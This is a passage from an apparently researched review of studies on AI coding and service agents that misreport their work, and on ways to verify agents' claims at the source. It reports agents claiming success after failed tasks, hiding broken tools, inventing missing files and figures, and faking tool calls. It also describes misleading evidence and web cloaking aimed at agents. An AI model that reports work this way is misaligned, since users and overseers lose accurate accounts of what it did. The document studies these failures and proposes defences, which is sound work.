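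The same study also tested whether reports drift towards what the agent had planned to do. When an agent departed from its plan, the sequence of actions in its report tended to resemble the plan more than the log. Part of this result is built into the measure. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the report cannot score as closer to the plan than to the log. Drift towards the plan remains plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret.

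Yang and colleagues, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, and Tang and colleagues all used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers chose to log, so their studies do not independently confirm one another. Tang and colleagues took more than a quarter of their sessions from it. Claude Code accounts for 82.9% of SWE-chat, and the collection does not include private company work.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the preceding records. Its instructions draw on the four categories of unfaithful claims. On 2,356 claims, they compared it with a baseline, the same model given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector found 87.0% of the claims that annotators had labelled unfaithful, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged had that label. For the baseline, the figures were 59.7% and 78.8%.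 FaithDetector's macro-F1 score, which weights performance on faithful and unfaithful claims equally, was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline.

The detector may perform worse in real use. Yang and colleagues scored it only on claims they had already identified, and they caution that it may share errors with their annotations. It also raised some unnecessary alarms, in one case flagging that nobody had confirmed that a file existed, though a successful installation normally creates that file.

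### Broken tools and invented files

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents 200 tasks that, unlike those in OverclaimBench, could not be completed as requested. In some, the tool for reading files was broken, or the file opened but did not contain the answer. In others, the requested file was unreadable but a decoy with a similar name was available. The rest asked the agent to download and use a document, but there was no download tool or the document did not exist.

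The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, when the file reader was broken, the agents answered without mentioning it in 62.5% of tasks. When the file lacked the answer, they answered without mentioning that in 76.4% of tasks. In 53.6% of the decoy tasks, they used the decoy without telling the user. They did not report the failed download in 72.1% of the tasks with no download tool and 60.7% of the tasks with a nonexistent document.

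Some agents made the missing file themselves. One task was to obtain and analyse a government white paper on AI security that did not exist. The agent noted that it could not find the paper, wrote one, saved it, analysed it and reported that both tasks had "finished successfully". Agents invented a file without disclosing it in 45.0% of the tasks with a nonexistent document and 22.3% of those with no download tool. An invented file is worse than a false sentence because a later reader, or another agent, may find it on disk and treat it as a source.

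GPT-5 never concealed that a document did not exist. It often wrote a substitute file but labelled it as synthetic, which Guo and colleagues counted as honest. When the file reader was broken, however, it failed to mention the fault in 62.5% of tasks, so its honesty about missing documents did not carry over to this other kind of failure.

The wording of the request made a large difference. Many file-reading tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list, which left agents little room to report a problem. Removing this requirement reduced silent answers from 87.5% to 47.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi-K2. Telling agents not to guess and to report problems also reduced concealment, from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5 and by less for the other two models tested.

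When Guo and colleagues (2026) presented the study at a conference, they added a test of a dedicated tool for reporting failure. The reporting tool reduced silent answers from 92.5% to 25.0% when the file reader was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing. Developers can therefore reduce some concealment by giving agents an obvious place to report failures, but the effect varies by task.

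The researchers caused every failure themselves, so the percentages measure what agents do after a failure, not how often failures occur. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

### Success claimed after a failed task

A customer-service agent changes records that the customer usually cannot inspect. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark that checks whether the database ends up in the required state. The agents failed 1,730 tasks. In 616 of those failures, or 35.6% of them and about 6% of all conversations, the agent's last message claimed success. For example, an airline agent might say that it had refunded $686 to the customer's card when the database contained no refund.

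A program identified false success from the wording of the last message in each failed conversation, so in some cases the agent may have taken the wrong action but described it truthfully. A manual check of 200 conversations matched the program's labels 91.5% of the time.

False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the system's state. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when the other party can check them. However, Advani cautions that telecom was the only such domain, had only 15 cases of false success, and may differ from the other domains in other ways.

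The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model's reasoning traces often contained arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had. In a second benchmark, AppWorld, false success made up 75.8% of failures. However, those runs used older models such as GPT-4o, and the figure excludes failures in which the agent recorded no verdict.

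Advani then asked five language models to judge whether the agents had completed their tasks. Given one false success and one real success, the best judge picked out the false one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. A simple classifier based on word patterns did much better within the same benchmark. If people reviewed the 10% of conversations that each method rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes using the classifier and 13% using the best judge, though half of the conversations the classifier flagged would be false alarms.

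The judge that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested was also too lenient, accepting 67% of the hand-checked claims, while the human reader accepted 36%. FaithDetector's better results may come from its newer model, or from checking each claim against the records rather than judging whether the task succeeded. No study has compared the methods on the same data.

An agent can also be wrong about success without contradicting anything it saw. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents, then tested the results on hidden cases. Agents built from scratch averaged 11.2 points out of 100, but only 6 of the 42 final reports on this work claimed a completion that the builder's own records contradicted. In separate tasks, where builders tried to improve an existing agent, 3 of 19 reports did so. None of the reports that admitted partial failure was contradicted.

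The low scores are consistent with the small number of contradicted reports because the builders never saw the hidden cases. Eleven builds scored at least 90 on the example cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. A builder that had passed its examples could honestly report success even if its agent did very poorly on the hidden cases.

The delivered agents also made false claims when they ran. In 13 of 33 deliveries that added features to existing products, Wang and colleagues found that the agents reported outcomes that their own logs or state contradicted. One declared its work complete but left four of the five required kinds of output empty in every hidden test.

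### What developers publish about their own models

AI companies report some of their own tests in system cards, which they release with new models. Digital Applied (2026) described one test from Anthropic's June 2026 card, in which a model had to summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

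Fable 5 did much worse on OverclaimBench, where it misled in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. The two results are compatible because a model can be honest about visible errors and still be unreliable about the limits of its own work. In Anthropic's test, the material the model had to summarise included the failures, while in OverclaimBench the agent had to notice which files it had never opened, without any tool output to flag them.

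The same card describes failures of Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, in everyday use at Anthropic. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), Anthropic examined 886 sessions and found that the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. These examples show that such behaviour occurs outside artificial tests, but not how often.

In the later card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. Anthropic also says the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed system prompts telling it to assert things it knew were false. A system prompt contains standing instructions, usually from the operator, so a user could receive a false report because the operator asked for one.

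*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings. OverclaimBench tested the GPT-5.6 models but not GPT-6 Astra, so its figures may not apply to OpenAI's newer models.

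### Omission, error and deception

The studies counted different things and divided by different totals:

| Source | What counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* | An untouched file that the report denied or did not mention | Reviews with an untouched file | 80.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one contradicted or unsupported claim | Sampled reports | 37.24% |
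| Tang and colleagues | Misreporting that a developer objected to | Objections of all kinds | 22.58% |
| Guo and colleagues | An undisclosed invented file | Tasks with a nonexistent document | 45.0% |
| Advani | A closing message that claimed success | Failed tau2-bench tasks | 35.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | A completion claim that the builder's records contradicted | Final reports on agents built from scratch | 6 of 42 |

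An average of these results would be meaningless because the failures they count differ in seriousness. An untouched file may contain nothing important and an unsupported claim may turn out to be true, but an invented medical record could harm someone. None of them gives the probability that the next report a user reads will be false.

The same false impression can also have different causes. In the payments case, the agent might write "fixed the main payment flow" and leave out the three failures, which is an omission. It might misread the output and write that all 40 tests pass, which is an error. Or it might know about the failures and still write that all 40 tests pass so that the developer accepts the work, which is deception.

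Omissions are the easiest to identify, because a researcher needs only the report and a list of what it should have disclosed. OverclaimBench separates them from explicit false claims. Telling error from deception is much harder. Yang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues could show that a claim conflicted with the agent's records, but the conflict could be an error, since a model may overlook a line in a long context. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause in about half of the misreporting cases.

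The individual traces from Guo and colleagues come closest to showing deception. In one, the agent searched for a drug dose, got "Dose found: None", and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. The agent that wrote its own white paper had noted that it could not find the real one. However, the percentages come from a judge that worked from the final answers, so they do not show how often an agent knowingly misled the user. Experiments could vary whether the agent expects someone to check its work, but none of these studies did.

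All the studies also assume that the transcript accurately records what the agent did, which is not always true. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites an incident in which at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. Even an authentic transcript cannot reveal an observation gap, so most of these methods would count a report based on a wrong tool output as accurate.

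## When the agent's own view is wrong, and how to check the state at its source

In an observation gap, an agent can report honestly and still be wrong, and the record won't show the error. The user needs evidence from the place where the change should have happened, such as the disk, the database or the card processor's system.

### Tools that return success for work they did not do

Many command-line programs ask a question before they act, such as whether to really delete a file, but nobody is there to answer when an agent runs them. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tested 158 such commands. Seven of the eight harnesses it examined close the program's input when no terminal is attached, so the program finds no answer and often falls back on a default. With the input closed, 18 of 156 commands returned an exit status of zero without performing the requested action. For example, `rm -i`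 left the files in place. Another 12 acted without the confirmation they normally ask for.

If the input is kept open instead, the program waits for an answer that never comes. At a terminal with nobody typing, 123 of 125 commands hung. The study's tool keeps the input open, detects what each process is waiting for and tells the agent. Across five models, false claims of success fell from 34 with closed input to 9 with the tool. It adds well under a millisecond to a typical command, but it detected only 85% of the waits in tests.

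Online services can also fail without reporting an error. Programs call a service through its API, and a reply with the status code 200 normally means success. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) found that 11 of 15 public research APIs sometimes returned this code with a wrong or incomplete answer. Ten of them ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which in the worst case was 691 times too large. Six of the 14 APIs that allowed the page-size test returned fewer results per page than requested, without an error.

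*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same behaviour in commercial services. One people-search service returned 28,417 results for the seniority "vp" and none for "vice_president", with no error either time. Bad values produced an error in all 111 tests where the API's machine-readable description listed or limited the accepted values. Where only the prose documentation did so, 44 of 61 bad values failed silently. Nearly all the errors came from a gateway in front of the services, and that gateway belongs to a company the researchers are affiliated with. When agents ended up with an empty result, 41% of the time they told the user that no matches existed, and 12% of the time they invented a figure. They tried a different value in 12% of cases, and it never worked.

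A tool can also return an error after doing the work. For example, if the connection times out after a payment service receives a request, the agent sees a failure even though the payment may have gone through. If the agent retries the request, it may pay twice.

How a tool signals failure affects what the agent reports. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt, agents asserted a value their tools had not returned or invented a reason for withholding one. This happened mostly when the tool's response did not declare the failure, and agents that received a clear failure signal reported it honestly. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) similarly traces fabrication to the moment an agent first accepts faulty data without noticing. Clear errors would therefore help, though Guo and colleagues' agents often did not mention a broken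 file reader.

### Stale data, faulty harnesses and second-hand claims

A correct reading can go out of date before the agent acts on it, for example if another program changes a customer record in the meantime. Many large services also copy each change between sites gradually, so an agent that checks right after a write may see the old state. It may then conclude that the write failed and repeat it.

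The harness can introduce errors beyond the truncated outputs and lost exit statuses in the payments case. In the *RECEIPT* tests, a Claude Code subagent started a program in background mode. The program stopped when the subagent returned, and the harness did not notify the agent. An agent may therefore report that a test server it started is still running when the server has stopped.

*Antigravity bug* (2026), a single unconfirmed user complaint about Google's coding tool Antigravity, describes a possible harness fault. According to the post, the tool displayed changes to seven files, the user clicked "Accept all", and the agent reported that the work was finished and the tests passed. The user then searched the disk and the project's history and found neither of the two new files. The agent said that its tools had returned success while the changes were still waiting for approval, and that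 it had made up the test results. The first would be an observation gap and the second a fabrication. However, this explanation comes from the same agent that made the false report, and the post is inconsistent about whether any of the edits reached the disk.

A lead agent that accepts a subagent's report without checking it has the same problem as a user who accepts an agent's report. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a subagent installed a downloaded add-on and reported success. The lead agent ordered no independent check before or after, although the evidence contradicted the subagent's account of the add-on's safety. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten fixes that agents had announced to other agents in a live system. For 40% of the claims about code, a search did not find the code. Ten claims are too few for a reliable rate, but an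 agent that wrongly believes a safeguard exists may skip its own precautions.

### Web pages that differ for agents

A web page can also differ depending on who requests it. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, visited 4,705 popular sites with two programs that differed only in the name they sent. One identified itself as an ordinary browser and the other as ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's page fetcher uses. The second program received the same page as the first on 74% of sites, received an altered page on 5% and was refused on 21%.

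An agent can see when a site refuses it, but it cannot tell when a page differs from the one its user would get. Most alterations were not aimed at AI, since a bot with an unknown name received altered pages on 2.9% of sites. Chen and colleagues found only four sites that served text for AI systems that they did not serve to browsers. One of them, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored copy in the version for AI agents.

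When the agent's copy lacked part of the page, its answers often differed materially from those based on the browser's copy. Depending on the model, such differences were 61 to 78 percentage points more common than between answers based on two browser visits. Established products are probably refused less often than the researchers measured, because many sites reject programs that cannot prove their identity. Anthropic's own fetcher received 77% of a sample of pages that the researchers' imitation of it had been refused. Chen and colleagues suggest that answer engines fetch each page a second time as a browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy.

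### Evidence that points the wrong way

The text an agent reads may be outdated, mistaken or written to mislead it. *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) defines an evidence-grounding defect as a failure in which an agent treats something it has read as sufficient reason to act, does not check it against the current evidence available to it, and ends up doing the wrong thing. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to upload a payment report to a particular address. The agent reads a false notice that the address is out of date and uses a different one. It then tells the user accurately that it changed the address, but is wrong about why the change was necessary.

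Their benchmark, EnvTrustBench, has 11 workplace scenarios, such as choosing a backup to restore or deciding whether a database migration can go ahead. An automated generator produced five cases for each scenario, or 55 in all. Every case had a correct path, a false path that the misleading evidence supported, and a way for the agent to check which was right, but the instructions did not tell the agent to check. The researchers ran each case five times on 14 combinations of model and harness (which they call a scaffold). The agents followed the false path in 3,206 of the 3,850 runs, or 83.3%.

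Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best but still followed the false path in 55.3% of its runs. OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst, at 96.4%. The same Qwen model failed in 67.3% of runs in Codex and 89.5% in OpenClaw, so the harness also made a difference. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 never took the false path in the database migration scenario. In one run, it read a downloaded script, recognised that running it would overwrite the migration decision, and checked the current records first.

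Sheng and colleagues caution that these results come from stress tests and do not estimate how often deployed agents fail. The generator also used each round's results to guide the next, which may have made later cases harder. Developers have since released newer models. The researchers also inspected four open-source harnesses and found that all four could block a risky command before it ran, but none required the agent to verify the evidence behind its decision.

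*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that, unlike those in EnvTrustBench, had no independent source to consult, though they could decline to answer. The researchers' software, Potemkin, sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return. They ran more than 11,000 tasks with five models from 2024.

In one set of experiments, the agents used ten search results to judge whether claims were true. The share of wrong verdicts, excluding cases where the agent declined to decide, rose from 7.9% with no false results to 40.2% with one and 57.9% with five. In the other set, the agents followed references between academic papers, some of which were fakes that led nowhere useful. Agents entered these dead ends in 59.1% of runs and, once inside, spent about half of their paper lookups on fakes. Llama-3 rarely entered them,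 mainly because it followed references in only 8 of 450 runs, and it got trapped in 7 of those.

The researchers repeated part of the study with five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With five false results, the newer models gave wrong verdicts 42.5% of the time on average, compared with 58.4% for the older models. They entered dead ends in 72.7% of runs, compared with 59% for the older models. Zhan and colleagues call this rate essentially unchanged, but that is true only if Llama-3, which had a low rate, is left out of the older average. Once in a dead end, the newer models wasted fewer lookups, 35.9% on average.

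Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false content and avoiding false trails are separate abilities. Statistical models trained to predict one kind of failure did little better than chance at predicting the other, which supports this. Their results for the five older models don't support their further claim that resistance to one often increases vulnerability to the other, since Qwen2.5 did worst on both and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did comparatively well on both.

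### Reading the state back and testing a condition

The simplest check at the source is to read the state back after changing it, for example by looking up a refund by its number in the card processor's records. This shows what the service had recorded at the moment of reading. The user has to trust the service and whoever does the reading, and the check usually takes one extra request.

Agents often read back badly. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, had seven models copy and delete files in a live data service with several sites, where each change had 30 seconds to take effect. In 56 ordinary copying runs, the file failed to arrive in time in 23, and the agents reported 21 of those as complete. They had read something back in 20 of the 21:

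| What the agent read before reporting success | Runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing at the destination, but it reported success anyway | 6 |
| The transfer job's acceptance, which it took for arrival | 5 |
| The file's real arrival, but after the deadline | 5 |
| The size of the whole folder instead of the file | 4 |
| Nothing, because it did not check | 1 |

Orzechowski and colleagues then gave the decision to a separate program. Before the task starts, an operator sets a condition that the program can test, such as the destination file having the right number of bytes. The program reads the service's state every three seconds until the deadline and passes the agent's "done" to the user only if the condition has held. Otherwise it waits longer or has the agent try again. In 112 copying runs, half of them with an artificial delay, the program accepted 109 completions, none of which later readings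 contradicted, and marked the other three as unverified. For the two models with billing data, the method raised model costs by 5% to 17%.

The timing of the reading also matters. A single automatic reading at the moment of the agent's report wrongly accepted 1 of the 56 ordinary copying runs and 9 of 16 failed deletions. Giving the agents the exact condition and deadline reduced failed copies from 23 to 8, but they still reported 6 of those 8 as complete.

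Programmers call a condition like this a postcondition, and meeting it proves only that the condition holds. A file of the right length may have the wrong contents. In Yang and colleagues' study of work reports, the agent that passed 225 tests and pushed to the wrong place would have met a condition about tests but not one about the pull request. Conditions have to cover every part of a change, because an invoice may exist but lack an amount.

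An agent can also check a postcondition to decide whether to retry. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) simulated services with lost replies, delayed updates and partial changes. In one task, an agent had to activate a customer account and send a single welcome message. At the highest fault level, agents repeated an action in 72% of runs when they simply retried, and in 20% when they tested the postcondition first. The simulation used one small model, two tasks and 25 runs per setting. Mansoor and colleagues also attached an identifier to each request so that a service could detect and ignore repeats. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), postcondition checks helped most when a change had only partly gone through, and not at all for a GPT model that already reported cautiously.

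Some conditions require no knowledge of the right answer. Suppose an agent asks how many refunds failed. The harness can also ask how many did not fail and how many there are in total, and the first two numbers should add up to the third. If the service ignores the filter, all three queries might return 500, and 500 plus 500 is not 500. Dip and colleagues used this kind of check on counts from a test service with built-in faults:

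| What happened after a failed check | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| The agent received a warning | 70.1% |
| The agent received a warning and permission to say the count could not be determined | 18.2% |
| The harness withheld the number | 1.7% |

The agents often noticed the warning and gave the number anyway. Dip and colleagues therefore argue that the harness should decide what happens after a failed check. *ToolGate* (2026) similarly accepts a tool's result only if its postcondition holds. Withholding the number mostly replaces a wrong answer with no answer, and the check takes two extra requests for each condition in a query. On nine real APIs with one filter misnamed in the documentation, 21.3% of answers were still wrong, down from 89.8%.

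### Snapshots and rollback

A postcondition covers what should have changed, but the agent may also have changed something else. Comparing snapshots of the state from before and after the run can reveal such changes. *StateForge* (2026) uses this method to build practice environments for agents. It records the state before and after each tool call and checks that reading tools changed nothing and writing tools changed only what they should. For code, Git makes these comparisons easy because it can list how the files it tracks differ from an earlier version.

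Comparing two snapshots proves that the state they cover differed between two moments, but not that the agent caused the difference, because other people and programs may have been working on the same system. The user has to trust the tool that took the snapshots, and the agent must not be able to edit the earlier one. Snapshots of a few source files take almost no resources, but frequent snapshots of a large, busy database require storage and careful timing.

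Rollback restores the earlier snapshot when a check fails. Orzechowski and colleagues describe STRATUS, a system of agents for repairing cloud services, which undoes a repair if it leaves the service in worse condition. Rollback cannot undo effects outside the system that took the snapshot, such as a sent email, and reversing a payment at another company requires a new transaction. It can also erase changes that other people made in the meantime and evidence of what went wrong, so the operator should save the faulty state first. Because a rollback is itself a write, the operator should read the state back afterwards.

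### The three failing tests

Suppose the payments agent reports that it has repaired the service and all tests pass. If a pipe hid failures from the agent's test output, the developer can find them by rerunning the tests, but not by rereading that output. A script can copy the exact version of the code that the agent delivered into a clean folder, run pytest there without a pipe, and save the full output and exit status. The run gives 37 passes, 3 failures and an exit status of 1, so the report is false, even if the agent accurately repeated the output it saw.

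A zero exit status would not be enough to accept the work, because pytest would also return zero if the agent had deleted the three failing tests or marked them to be skipped. A better postcondition is that all 40 tests ran and passed. The developer should also compare the test files with the earlier version, because an agent could keep the total at 40 by replacing a hard test with an easy one. The tests should run in the clean folder because they could pass in the agent's own folder only because of a file that it never delivered.

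If the repair involves refunds, the script can create one in the card processor's test system and look it up there by its number. The refund may remain pending, so the script should keep checking until a set deadline. The whole check requires one more test run and the time to write the script. The developer still has to trust the tests, the computer that runs them and the script, which the agent must not be able to change. Even with 40 passing tests, the repair may fail in cases that no test covers.

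### Evidence signed at the source

A developer can rerun tests, but a customer usually can't query a bank's or a shop's internal systems. The organisation that holds the state can instead sign a statement about it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the statement and whether anyone has altered it since.

| Evidence | What it proves | Whom the user must trust | Main cost |
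|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt signed by the harness | The harness recorded this call and this output | The operator and its key | Little, beyond managing the key |
| Receipt signed by the service | The service acknowledged this request and result | The service and its key | Each service has to adopt it |
| Proof of a web server's response | The site sent this content over this connection | The notary and the web's certificate system | Extra computation and a notary |
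| Attested execution | A particular program ran on protected hardware | The chip maker and whoever reviewed the program | Suitable hardware and a review of the program |
| Cart signed by the merchant | The merchant offered these goods at this price | The merchant and its key | Merchants and payment firms have to adopt it |

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which the harness, the software that runs the agent's tools, signs a receipt for each tool call. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the input and output. The model has no access to the signing key, so it cannot forge a valid receipt for a call that never happened. But if a pipe has turned a failed test into a success, the harness will sign the wrong result. The same secret key is also used to sign and check receipts, so anyone who can check one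 could forge one. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) avoids this by checking receipts with a public key, and it moves the signing to a separate process outside the agent.

The receiving service can provide stronger evidence. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for it. A card processor's receipt could show that it had accepted a refund even if the harness lost the reply. To show that the money had arrived, the processor would also have to sign a later statement about settlement. Signatures from AI companies don't provide this kind of evidence. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic signs blocks of Claude's reasoning so that its systems can later confirm that Claude produced them. Those signatures don't show what a tool did.

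Users can get some evidence without any change to the service. An ordinary encrypted web connection does not let the user prove to others what the site sent, because both ends hold the same session keys and the user could have made up the reply. Protocols such as TLSNotary add a third party, the notary, which holds part of the secret during the connection, so the user's software cannot forge the site's reply unless it colludes with the notary. The proof shows what the site sent, but not whether the information was true. As Chen and colleagues' results show, the site may also have sent a person something different.

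Attested execution proves which program ran. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip signs a hash of the program, and the program can attach its result to the signed statement. If the payments tests ran this way, the operator could not easily report 37 passes as 40. Someone would still need to confirm that the hash belongs to the right test program, and the method does not show whether the program's input was correct. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to attack these protected areas.

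Agent payment protocols apply signatures to purchases. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, the merchant signs a cart that lists the goods and the price. A user who is present signs the cart to approve it, which makes it a cart mandate. A user who won't be present can sign an intent mandate in advance, which sets limits such as a maximum price. That signature covers the limits but not the item the agent chooses. If an agent reports a price of $80 and the signed cart lists $95, the user can prove the discrepancy. The signatures don't prove that the merchant shipped the goods, so the user still needs to check the order with the merchant or the carrier.

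## What guarantees a user can ask for

A user who wants to know what really happened is asking for several guarantees, and evidence for one may not establish the others. For example, a card processor's signed receipt proves that the processor accepted a refund, but not that the developer approved it or that the agent made no other refunds. Considering each guarantee separately makes it easier to see which ones a piece of evidence supports.

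### Seven guarantees

| Guarantee | What it means | What failure looks like in the payments case |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The event in the record really happened | The log shows a refund that the card processor never made |
| Completeness | The record contains every relevant event | The log leaves out the test run with three failures |
| Integrity | Nobody has changed an entry since the harness wrote it | Someone edits "3 failed, 37 passed" to "40 passed" |
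| Freshness | The state shown is still the state now | All 40 tests passed, but the agent then edited the code again |
| Source | The user knows who or what produced each piece of information | The line "40 passed" looks like pytest output, but the model wrote it |
| Authorization | Someone entitled to approve the action approved it with these details | The developer approved a $20 refund and the agent issued one for $200 |
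| Access | The user can obtain the evidence and read it | The log is on a server where the developer has no account |

Financial auditors have long distinguished occurrence from completeness. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a US standard on audit evidence, lists them as separate assertions, because accounts can contain only real transactions and still leave some out. The developer can test occurrence by taking each refund in the agent's log and looking it up at the card processor, but to test completeness, they have to start from the processor's list and look for each refund in the log.

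Integrity does not imply completeness either. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run and writes each decision to a tamper-evident log. Shaw deliberately weakened the service so that its database confirmed each entry before saving it to disk, then crashed the database. Over five runs, the log lost seven decisions that clients had already received. It still passed its integrity check every time, because only its newest entries were missing. If one of those decisions had allowed a $450 refund, an auditor would have found no record of it and no sign that anything was missing.

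The normal version saves each decision to disk before answering. Shaw ran it 70 times, mostly with injected faults such as crashes and full storage, and every decision that a client received was in the log. But 287 requests that never got an answer also had a decision in the log, so an entry does not show that the action ran. *ToolFence* (2026), a system for checking tool calls, includes a similar warning that a recorded call may not have succeeded. Shaw's result also assumes an honest operator and an agent that cannot act without going through the service. At low load, writing the log took about 45% of the server's time for each decision.

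An entry can also be genuine but cover less than it seems to. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) discusses a company that recorded digital fingerprints of the content at 3,413 public web addresses. The company had to exclude 82 of them because it might have read only part of the content, and 74 of those readings stopped at exactly the size limit. Each fingerprint was correct for the part the company had read. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what it left out and why. Under that rule, a harness that shortened the payments test output would have to label it as an excerpt.

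The freshness of evidence depends on when someone observed it. Under the PCAOB standard, watching a procedure provides evidence only about the moment of watching. A test result should therefore come with the time of the test and the exact version of the code tested.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that establishes the source of an instruction by accepting only messages authenticated with the user's own key. It ignores any user identity supplied by the agent's software. ToolFence labels each detail of a tool call as coming from the user, a named tool or the model. A developer who sees that the model supplied the amount of a refund would have a reason to look more closely.

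Authorization requires more than valid credentials. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) points out that credentials show what an agent can do, not whether the user's request justifies a particular call. For example, an agent with permission to issue refunds can issue the wrong one without breaking any access rule.

### Measuring how auditable an agent is

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, offer a way to measure how much of this a record supplies. In their framework, an audit should establish what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible and what protects the record. Each part corresponds to a dimension with two measures:

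| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record; average share of the necessary details kept for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record shows; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Share of policies that the record can decide; time from a violation until the record reveals it |
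| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions that an auditor can trace back to whoever started them; average length of the chain the auditor can trace |
| Evidence integrity | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify the record |

If the payments agent takes ten relevant actions and the log records eight, the action coverage rate is 8/10, or 0.8. If an auditor needs five details to reconstruct each action (the command, folder, output, exit status and time) but the log keeps only the command and time, record fidelity is 2/5, or 0.4. A log can therefore record every action and still be of little use to an auditor if it omits most of these details.

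The lifecycle measures also detect different problems. A log that shows nine of ten phases has a coverage of 0.9, whether the missing phase was a single retry or a subagent's thousand-step run. The total length of the gap distinguishes the two. The chain of responsibility might run from the test program back through a subagent and the main agent to the developer. If the log does not show that the main agent delegated the tests, responsibility can be traced back only as far as the subagent.

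The integrity scale runs from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change the record unnoticed. At level 1, the system allows new entries but no changes to existing ones. At level 2, it links entries cryptographically, and at level 3, it signs them so that outsiders can check them.

The most useful result is Nian and colleagues' proof that a policy is undecidable whenever every log entry that could help decide it lacks a detail the policy requires, however many other events the log contains. For example, if the developer's policy forbids deployment unless the tests returned an exit status of zero, but the log never includes exit statuses, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied. An operator should therefore choose the policies first and then decide what to log.

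Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if seven of the ten measures meet thresholds that the operator sets. The other three (detection time, chain length and verification time) describe the quality and burden of an audit. The framework includes no guidance on setting the thresholds.

The evidence shows that parts of the approach are practical. A tool that checked calls before they ran and wrote signed records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security problems, but these are only indirect evidence of poor auditability. In a third set of experiments, a hidden statistical signal in agents' text helped identify which agent had written what after the names were removed, though agent-level attribution reached only 21.5% to 24.5%. The researchers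 built all three tools themselves and have not fully audited a deployed system.

The measures are also easier to define than to calculate. To compute the action coverage rate, the auditor needs to know how many relevant actions the agent took, and a log that may be incomplete cannot provide that number. Record fidelity checks that a detail is present but not that it is true, so an exit status of zero counts even if a pipe hid three failures. None of the ten measures covers freshness or whether the user can obtain the record.

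### What a claim must name

A follow-up by some of the same researchers starts from the claim that someone wants to check. According to Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a claim is auditable only if it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and period it covers
- the records needed, which must be obtainable, and who writes them
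- the rule for deciding the verdict

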